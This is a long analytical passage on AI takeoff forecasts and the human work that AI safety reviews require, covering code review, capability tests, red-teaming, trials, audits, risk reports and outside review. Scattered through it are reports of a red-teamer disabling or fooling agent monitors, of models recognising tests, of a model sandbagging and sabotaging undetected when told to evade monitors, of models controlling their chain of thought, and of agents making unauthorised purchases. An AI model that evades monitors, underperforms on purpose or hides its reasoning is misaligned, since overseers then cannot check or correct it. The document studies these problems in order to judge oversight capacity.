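In the same update, the group changed the full model so that a software improvement takes effect only after a training run has used it. This delay is the fixed time in the formula, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

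In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then revised their forecasts in response to METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, they calculate that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than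 on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

They reached the 2027 date by several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
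| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Davidson's toy model, which they also consulted, puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from one company. The February date follows almost directly from METR's estimate, which is very uncertain. The date moves later if the model must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. The forecasters published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. The blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat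 under 50%, and worries that some people treat this possibility as the baseline. He would still be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

### The sequence of models in AI 2027

The same group's earlier work, AI 2027, is a forecast-based scenario that follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through a series of models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of its co-authors suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

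In the scenario, Agent-1 is helping with research by early 2026. Agent-2 follows in January 2027, Agent-3 in March and Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, in September. If the company then races ahead instead of slowing down, it has Agent-5 by the end of the year. The three gaps from Agent-2 to Agent-5 average about 16 weeks. With the illustrative numbers above, the formula gives that interval at a research speed-up of less than three.

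Even this fast scenario doesn't need very short intervals between its named models, because most of the acceleration comes from the size of the steps. Counting only the named models also misses some of the change, since OpenBrain keeps training Agent-2 after putting it to work and updates it every day. Reviewers at such a company would have to decide when the daily updates had added up to a new model.

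Events have moved somewhat more slowly than the scenario on most measures. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated the actual pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. In November, though, they judged that the speed-up from AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Objections from Naam and Ord

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do on real research. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs on their own staff's tasks. He looks at how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete 80% of the time. The figure is about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible tasks, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, and the original AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

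Part of the difference comes from how people measure task length. METR measures a task by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the code could be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but finds it leaves most of the gap unexplained. A benchmark also needs tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the messiness of real work.

Forecasters could reply that exponential growth would close a 100-fold gap in about seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Naam answers that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than that between June and October, so the gap is widening. This is the stronger part of his case because it concerns the rate of growth as well as the starting point.

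But his data doesn't directly measure how much AI speeds up research. An assistant that reliably handles 16-minute tasks could speed up research a lot if its user can check the results quickly and run many tasks at once, even if it is far from replacing researchers. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

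In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord raises a more basic doubt about explosive growth, based on the "generation time", the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. Many economic models treat improvement as continuous, so they can produce a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date. Ord shows that if the loop runs in separate steps, such a curve is possible only if the length of the steps shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

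Suppose research speed doubles with each generation, so that research takes 16 weeks, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. Total research time would never exceed 32 weeks, however many generations followed. If each generation also needs 10 fixed weeks, the intervals become 26, 18, 14, 12 and 11 weeks. The first five generations then take 81 weeks, and each later one adds at least 10 more.

Ord expects some floor of this kind. He points out that feedback loops in AI range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for new ways of making chips. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of gains while the rest stays the same. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If each trip round the loop takes 26 weeks and doubles the effect of an improvement, that effect can't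 double faster than every 26 weeks, no matter how much research a company does in between.

A minimum interval between generations doesn't limit how much each generation improves. If every generation improves by the same proportion, progress settles into fast exponential growth, and if the proportion grows, progress keeps accelerating. Ord notes that even a simple tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-paced progress each year. His argument therefore makes the most extreme forecasts less likely, but it doesn't make the remaining ones safe.

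### Evidence that would favour each side

The next set of OpenAI data would test Naam's argument. If the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 minutes to about two hours within a year. If it is still under half an hour by then, forecasts that rely on benchmark trends will look much too fast. Repeating METR's investigation in 2027 would also help, because a speed-up still near twofold would be hard to reconcile with the faster AI Futures projections.

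The best evidence about the feedback loop would come from an experiment inside a company. The company could randomly give some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much each team achieves. This would show whether an extra ECI point raises research productivity by more or less than 15%. The company could also vary how much computing power each team has for experiments, which would show how soon chips become the limit.

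Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Some evidence may come sooner from Anthropic, whose delayed pretraining run is due to start in January 2027. If the run takes three months, no model built on it can be finished before April. If Anthropic trains a much better model than Fable 5.2 before then, that model must come from a base the company already has, and the length of a pretraining run would limit the interval less than the formula assumes.

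## What human work each safeguard requires

The formula for the succession interval treats the tests a developer won't skip as one block of fixed time, but they range from reading a small code change, which one engineer can do in an hour, to running a laboratory trial with beginners, which can take most of a year. Developers rarely disclose how many staff hours these checks take, so the best dates and figures come from outside reviewers, and the rest are rough estimates.

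If people can do a check while the next model trains, the check doesn't delay the developer, but its findings may arrive too late to change how that model's training run is set up.

### Review of code and data changes

An engineer reads a proposed change to the training code, or a sample of new training data, and works out how it will affect the model. The engineer needs to know both machine learning and the developer's own systems, because a harmful mistake can look like ordinary code. For example, a single wrong line in the grader for a coding task could reward a model for hiding a failed test.

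No developer has published how many hours code review takes. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, so reviewers mostly read code that no colleague wrote. Suppose an engineer used to merge 250 lines a day, and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. Checking that engineer's work took 50 minutes a day. If the engineer now merges eight times as much, as Anthropic's typical engineer did by June, checking it takes nearly seven hours.

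A company can shorten the review of changes to a training run by dividing them among more reviewers. But this makes it harder to catch changes that look harmless separately and cause problems together. The review has to finish before the run starts, because a reviewer who finds a flaw in the dataset after that can only recommend stopping the run or starting it again.

### Capability tests

Computers do most of the work of running a capability test, but people prepare it and review the results. Specialists write the tasks, make sure each has a correct answer that a program can recognise, and build the software the model works through. Afterwards they read transcripts to see whether the model cheated, ran into a bug or genuinely failed. This work requires experts in the subject being tested, such as security researchers for cyber capability and biologists for biological knowledge.

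Testing AI agents can be quick once the tasks are ready. The UK's AI Security Institute carried out 122 agent runs in late July 2026 and reported on them within about ten days. The shortest gap between Anthropic's main releases since June was 21 days, more than twice as long. Each run is one attempt by an AI agent at a task, and many can go on at once, so doubling the number of runs need not double the time.

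Writing new tasks is slower, partly because evaluators such as METR also have to time people on them. METR explained in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that most of its tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. Frontier models could already do many of them, so METR was building longer ones. If each new task takes a person a 40-hour week and three people try it to give a reliable average, 20 tasks need 2,400 hours of contractors' time. Sixty contractors could do that in a week, but hiring more wouldn't make it faster, because each attempt takes one person a full week.

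A developer can reuse good tasks until models get nearly all of them right. Anthropic had reached this point with its best task-based tests of automated research by August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Evaluators also need the developer's help to interpret the scores. When METR tested GPT-5, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. Because the developer's staff have to find such answers, an outside test also takes up their time.

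### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers attack a model or its safeguards as a malicious user, or a misbehaving model, might. In one exercise, described in METR's June progress report (METR, 2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher had access to internal systems and, acting in place of a model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

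METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard. The monitors hadn't seen the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. The conclusion is reasonable for models that plan in text the monitors can read, but it would fail for a model that could plan an attack without writing it down.

If the researcher worked full time, even two weeks would be 80 hours of work for one person to test one kind of safeguard at one company. More attackers would probably find more weaknesses in the same period, although each would first have to learn how the internal systems work. Red-teaming also has no natural end. A successful attack is a clear result, but if an attacker fails after 80 hours, someone has to decide whether another 80 would be worthwhile.

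People can red-team a finished model while its successor trains, and they also need to retest safeguards already in use. Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. Regular red-teaming of the filters might have exposed it much sooner.

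### Trials with human participants

Some dangers depend on what a person can do with a model's help, and the most direct way to measure this is to give the model to some people and not to others. The main example is a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested whether chatbots that score well on written biology tests also help beginners do real laboratory work.

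The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 novices, randomly assigned to work with large language models (77) or with only the internet (76). Participants attempted five tasks that modelled the laboratory work of viral reverse genetics, a method of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. To limit bias from researchers' expectations, the team registered its analysis plan in advance and kept investigators from knowing who was in which group.

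The main measure was how many people completed the whole workflow. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the five differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded. It fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.059).

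In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. These results suggest that mid-2025 models helped beginners a little, but only nine people finished the workflow, so the trial couldn't rule out a much larger effect or none at all.

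The team published its results in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began. In that time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with a 2026 model, so the mildly reassuring result applies to models that are now several generations old.

Extra staff would have shortened only part of this delay. The six months between the last laboratory session and publication went to analysis, writing and other work, which a larger team could probably have finished in weeks. The trial itself was harder to shorten, because beginners need time to learn and repeat failed steps, and extra staff can't make cells grow faster. Enrolling 300 participants would have given a more precise answer, but no sooner. Even if analysis had taken no time, the trial would have lasted about as long as the 84 days between Claude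 Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

METR's trials of AI coding tools are easier to speed up than the biology trial, in which each result required one person to spend weeks in a laboratory. Each developer in METR's trials does many short tasks, some with AI and some without, so recruiting twice as many people roughly halves the time needed to collect a given number of results. The first trial had 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks, and by late 2025 a follow-up had about 40 developers and 300 completed tasks.

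Such trials also need more kinds of staff than most safeguards do, to recruit participants, run a safe laboratory, supervise beginners, score their work and analyse the data. If each of the 153 novices had spent 100 hours in the laboratory, the participants alone would have worked 15,300 hours.

### Alignment audits

Auditors put a model into situations where it might misbehave, examine what it does, and judge whether any odd behaviour comes from bad goals, confusion or a badly designed test. They need to understand how training shapes behaviour and have enough time with the particular model to recognise what is normal for it.

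Developers don't publish the hours they spend on this, but Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives a rough idea of the human work involved. In August, automated systems analysed more than a billion decisions by the company's research and engineering agents and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If each case takes a reviewer two hours to understand, the reviews take 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs. An audit of a new model would take more, because auditors also have to design the situations in which they test it.

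If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, auditors have to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A large company can run that many at the same time. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working simultaneously in August. But if a behaviour emerges only after several days of work on one task, auditors have to wait days to see it, however many tasks they run in parallel. OpenAI's staff ran into this kind of problem when they used a long-running model internally and found failures that earlier tests had missed.

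An audit can also cover a whole company instead of one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week window. Such an audit doesn't have to restart with each new model, but its findings may not hold for the agents a company uses three months later.

### The written risk report

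Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that it describes the company as of July 15, about a month before publication, and says such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, before the report came out.

Specialists have to assess each kind of risk separately, then someone has to make the parts fit together. Anthropic hasn't published how long this took. If each page needed five hours of research, writing and checking, the report would have taken about 930 hours. Reading it carefully at three minutes a page takes more than nine hours.

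The February report shows that more hours don't always produce better evidence. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that the model couldn't automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines this survey in detail. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.

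Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had changed their minds. One never directly answered the question, but Anthropic's summary counted that person as a no. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could still bias the result.

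METR recommended that the survey offer an option for a chance below 1%, use neutral wording and sample more people. These changes would take little staff time. Even if 100 employees spent half an hour each, the total would be 50 hours. METR also doubts that people can judge accurately how much AI helps them, and asking more people wouldn't fix that.

### Outside review of the risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best record of how long outside review takes. The first was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which is dated October 28 and covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic published its report together with this review and an internal one, but Opus 4 had been out for about five months by then.

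In 2026, METR published its reviews some weeks after Anthropic's reports. The starting points below differ because METR didn't give the same dates each time.

| What METR reviewed | Time counted from | Published | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Report dated February 11 | March 12 | 4 weeks |
| February risk report, automated research | Start of review, March 6 | May 8 | 9 weeks |
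| August risk report, misalignment | Public report, August 14 | October 20 | Almost 10 weeks |
| August risk report, automated research | Models of July 15 | November 5 | 16 weeks |

For the first of these, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about specific parts of its report, so even the fastest review took a fair amount of the company's time.

According to METR's record of the second review, it received Anthropic's supplementary evidence on March 6 and sent the company a list of disagreements on March 25. It shared a full draft on April 14, delivered two finished versions on April 27 and published them on May 8. More than a third of those nine weeks came after METR shared the draft, while the two organisations exchanged comments and Anthropic checked the text for sensitive information.

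By May 8, Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated risky research, rather than on the evidence in Anthropic's report. No number of reviewers could have had the evidence from public use before release.

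The review of the misalignment section took even longer to appear, though the work was lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Three people shouldn't need ten weeks to read one document, so most of that time was probably spent waiting, perhaps for comments, approval or a gap in the reviewers' schedules.

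The most important finding came from the fourth review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that threshold is the point at which AI doubles Anthropic's pace, and the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development by then.

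If the models had crossed the threshold by July 15, those protections were already due. The public learned 16 weeks later that this was plausible. By then, Anthropic had released three more models and finished training at least two others that it kept internal.

Anthropic didn't have to wait 16 weeks for the information. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version of the August report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." Someone could have published that correction in August, but METR reviewed the section as part of its larger acceleration assessment, which took the equivalent of two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 1,100 hours. The larger study gave the finding much better support, and METR might not have trusted a single indicator without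 it. A short early note followed by the full study would have given the public a prompt correction and, later, the evidence to support it.

Preparation takes time too. ETV Bharat quoted Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that the company and METR had started setting up the assessment earlier in the year.

### The final decision

The last step needs few people. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to understand the evidence well enough to reject it, so they must read a great deal and question the specialists who wrote it. Nobody has published how many hours they spend. Adding people wouldn't make the decision faster and might make it slower.

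This decision is useful only if leaders make it before the activity it governs begins. A large reinforcement-learning run, for example, has to wait until they decide whether to start it, as OpenAI's did in August. Decisions about the July 15 models went ahead without METR's verdict on them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but, as thezvi notes, had not done so.

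### Work that more staff can speed up

The elapsed time for a check has two parts, much like the succession interval:

review latency = waiting time + review hours ÷ hours reviewers can work per week

METR's two and a half people worked a combined total of roughly 100 hours a week on the acceleration assessment. Ten people working a combined 400 hours a week could get through the same 1,100 hours in under three weeks, but the real saving would be smaller. METR changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic down as more detailed data arrived, according to the summary that thezvi reproduces, and that kind of rethinking has to happen in sequence. METR also depended heavily on two Anthropic researchers, and ten reviewers would have been competing for their time.

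The table uses the 1,100 hours and the other documented figures. The 2,400 hours for new tasks is the illustration above.

| Safeguard | Expertise | Human hours | Elapsed time | Can overlap with next training run? | Would more staff shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data review | Engineers who know the training system | Unknown | Unknown, probably hours or days per change | Not for changes that run uses | Mostly |
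| Capability tests | Task writers and subject specialists | Unknown, perhaps 2,400 for 20 new week-long tasks | About 10 days for 122 runs | Yes | Yes, down to the length of the longest task |
| Expert red-teaming | Security and subject specialists | At least 80 for one exercise, if full time | Weeks | Yes | Partly |
| Trials with participants | Laboratory staff, subject specialists, statisticians | Unknown | About 8 months for the biology trial | Yes, but results come late | Only the analysis |
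| Alignment audits | Researchers who study model behaviour | Unknown | Unknown, at least the length of the longest task | Yes | Partly |
| Written risk report | Specialists in each risk | Unknown | 30 days after the date it describes | Yes | Partly |
| Outside review | Independent researchers with access | About 1,100 for one deep assessment, otherwise unknown | 4 to 16 weeks | Yes | Partly |
| Final decision | Senior leaders | Unknown | Unknown | Not with a run that depends on it | No |

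Hiring can't remove the waiting time, but overlapping groups can sometimes make results more frequent. A laboratory could enrol a new group of beginners every month and give each group the newest model. Each group would still take three months, but once the first had finished, a new result would arrive every month. Every result would still describe a model at least three months old, and the laboratory would need space, supervisors and volunteers for three groups at once.

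## Why review costs more as models become more capable

Even with the same staff and methods, a developer would take longer to check each new model. Harder tasks take more time to prepare, old tests stop giving useful information, and each model produces more work for people to read. Computers can do part of the extra work, but much of it falls on specialists who are already hard to find.

### Longer tasks

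METR's best-known measure of AI capability, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. To measure it, testers need tasks that the agent sometimes fails. If the agent completes nearly all of them, testers learn only that its horizon is longer than their tasks can measure. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR could place the model's horizon only between 5 and 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

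Longer tasks cost more because METR pays people to attempt them. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 16 hours requires 30 × 3 × 16 = 1,440 hours of work. If time horizons double every four months, as they did on METR's original chart, the tasks have to be eight times as long after a year.

| Months from now | Hours per task | Total human hours | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
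| 0 | 16 | 1,440 | 2 working days |
| 4 | 32 | 2,880 | 4 working days |
| 8 | 64 | 5,760 | 8 working days |
| 12 | 128 | 11,520 | 16 working days |

The last column assumes that 90 people work at once, one on each attempt. After a year, each task lasts more than three working weeks, and timing all 30 takes five or six person-years of labour. The growth may be faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a doubling time of about 3.6 months from METR's latest update. At that rate, the tasks would be ten times as long after a year, and the total would rise to about 14,500 hours.

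These totals are also too low because METR averages only successful attempts. If half of the attempts fail after taking as long as the successful ones, the 11,520 hours become 23,040. METR's contractors are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. Probably few of them can leave their other work for three weeks to do a timed exercise.

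People also have to check the AI's attempts. METR gives an agent six tries at each task, or about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. In practice an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people examine runs in which the agent may have cheated. METR says it has limited capacity, and by the summer it had not published time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

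### Estimating difficulty instead of timing it

Testers can avoid much of this work by estimating how long a task would take. Three experts who each spend an hour on an estimate use three hours per task, while three people who each work through a 128-hour task use 384 hours.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 20 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. For tasks without reliable human times, METR already used either expert estimates or the time someone had taken while checking that the task worked.

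Relying on experts' estimates of task length makes the horizon itself less certain. If experts estimate 40 hours for tasks that really take 80, an agent that succeeds at them half the time appears to have a horizon half as long as its true one. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to Astra, which Faisal says can finish tasks of about a working week, its true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

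The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. But the slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gives its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data. Estimates for very long tasks could have the same problem, since people have little experience of timing them.

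Even accurate measurements of how long tasks take people are an uneven guide to how hard those tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off among tasks that take several weeks, and testers can't find out without such tasks.

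### Saturated tests

OpenAI's models, like Anthropic's, are outgrowing their developer's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent, because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI also thinks that score differences on HealthBench, a test of medical answers that is just over a year old, are close to being mostly noise. Astra scored 58.3 on it, 1.3 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, but led Sol by 4.2 points on a newer version for clinicians.

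Testers can still find failures with a saturated test by running it many more times. On another prompt-injection test, the share of attacks that OpenAI's models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Collecting 100 failures to study therefore takes about 47,600 attacks, up from about 2,650. Computers can run those attacks, so the extra human work is small if the existing attacks are still the right ones.

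Harder tests find failures faster, but someone has to build them. Although Astra had almost stopped failing OpenAI's own test, harder attacks still succeeded often enough to matter. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra and estimated that attackers allowed 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

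Replacing a test also makes it harder to compare models over time. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, probably because the new tasks differed slightly in difficulty. Keeping the same tasks also causes problems as models approach the top of the scale. In March, METR (2026) found that a modelling mistake had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, and fixing it cut some recent results by up to 20%. Analysts have to spend more time on choices that barely mattered when models failed more often.

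### Models that recognise tests

An alignment test is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (METR *Notes*) used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

Testers therefore also have to measure whether a model can distinguish a test from real use, and whether it tends to do so. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined both while testing four models for sabotage. Each model worked as a research assistant in simulations of an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. The team could read the full chain of thought for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5.

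Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), counts how often a model mentions that it may be in an alignment test. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This measure alone can't show whether Sol recognised fewer tests or recognised just as many and mentioned it less often.

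Apollo Research had only about three days to test Astra, according to the software company MindStudio. In three days, a team can find common bad behaviour, but it has much less chance of ruling out behaviour that is rare or that depends on the model believing nobody is watching. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo concluded in *Scheming research* only that it had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in its baseline models.

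OpenAI has also become more careful about its own alignment results. Six days after releasing Astra, it expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". For example, the zero rate of cheating on its honeypot test comes from two planted services during unusually hard cybersecurity tasks.

Building a test from real work can make it harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. This removes many of the clues that give artificial scenarios away, and a company can reuse the simulation for its next model. However, the tasks only cover what staff already ask Codex to do, so people still have to invent scenarios for rarer and more dangerous situations.

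### Less informative reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought is one of the easiest ways to find out why it did something, but this becomes less reliable as models learn to control what they write there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI also told Astra to try to evade its monitors. Astra could underperform on tests without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. These experiments are weak evidence that the model would do the same unprompted, but they limit what a clean result can prove. MindStudio notes that OpenAI itself concedes evaluators probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was covertly underperforming on its own initiative.

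The change also affects how to read Astra's good results. In the Codex simulation, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI assigned those flags by judging the chain of thought. If Astra reveals less there, part of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Tests that look at actions are more convincing. In simulated workplaces, without extra instructions about when to ask for confirmation, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra probably did improve, but reviewers now need evidence from its actions as well as its chain of thought to conclude that.

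Small changes in training can increase a model's control over its reasoning. In an experiment in METR's *Notes* from April 2026, researchers trained four models on a few examples of following instructions about how to write their chain of thought. On tasks unlike those examples, the models' average ability to control their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Both figures are low, but the result suggests a developer could weaken this kind of review by accident.

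An earlier METR experiment found that hidden work was easier to detect when the hidden task was harder, presumably because the model had to reason more in text. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit offers less protection as models become able to do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning.

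### More output to read

People also have more to check because many researchers now direct several agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the daily work done by OpenAI's agents rose from half a working day per researcher to 5.7 working days, where a working day is eight hours of continuous work. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

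A researcher who spent the whole day checking would have had two hours for every hour of agent work at the old rate, but has about ten and a half minutes at the new one. Some hours of agent work produce little to read, since an agent watching a training run may report a single line. But apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

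Agent use is also growing quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, slightly more than double September's. Documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. That is a large increase for human work, but it took eight months, and much of that time goes to research rather than review.

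Investigators looking into an incident face all of its records at once. The records of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which METR investigated, involved about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each item would need almost 1,170 hours, slightly more than METR's entire assessment of Anthropic took. One minute is also too short for many items, because a message may make sense only alongside others that different agents wrote hours earlier. Dividing the records among 30 readers would cut the first pass to about a week, but no single reader would know everything that happened. Investigators can sample the records or use AI tools to sort them, but either way they have to decide how much they are willing to miss.

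### Fewer people who can judge the work

As AI systems take on harder problems, fewer people can tell whether the answers are right. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each one, checking them all once would take 14,440 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Mathematicians couldn't share this work evenly, because a manuscript in a narrow field may have only a handful of qualified readers, who also have their own research to do.

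New training methods are similarly difficult to check. A change to how a model learns may work for reasons that only a few researchers at the company understand, and those researchers are often the ones building the next model. Review takes time away from that work, so their employer has a reason to limit how much of it they do.

Tests of judgement also need expert reviewers. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, and METR staff scored the results. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. An answer key could not have replaced those reviewers, because judging whether an evaluation is useful requires experience of running evaluations. If a model had produced 500 designs instead of five, reviewing them would have taken a hundred times as long.

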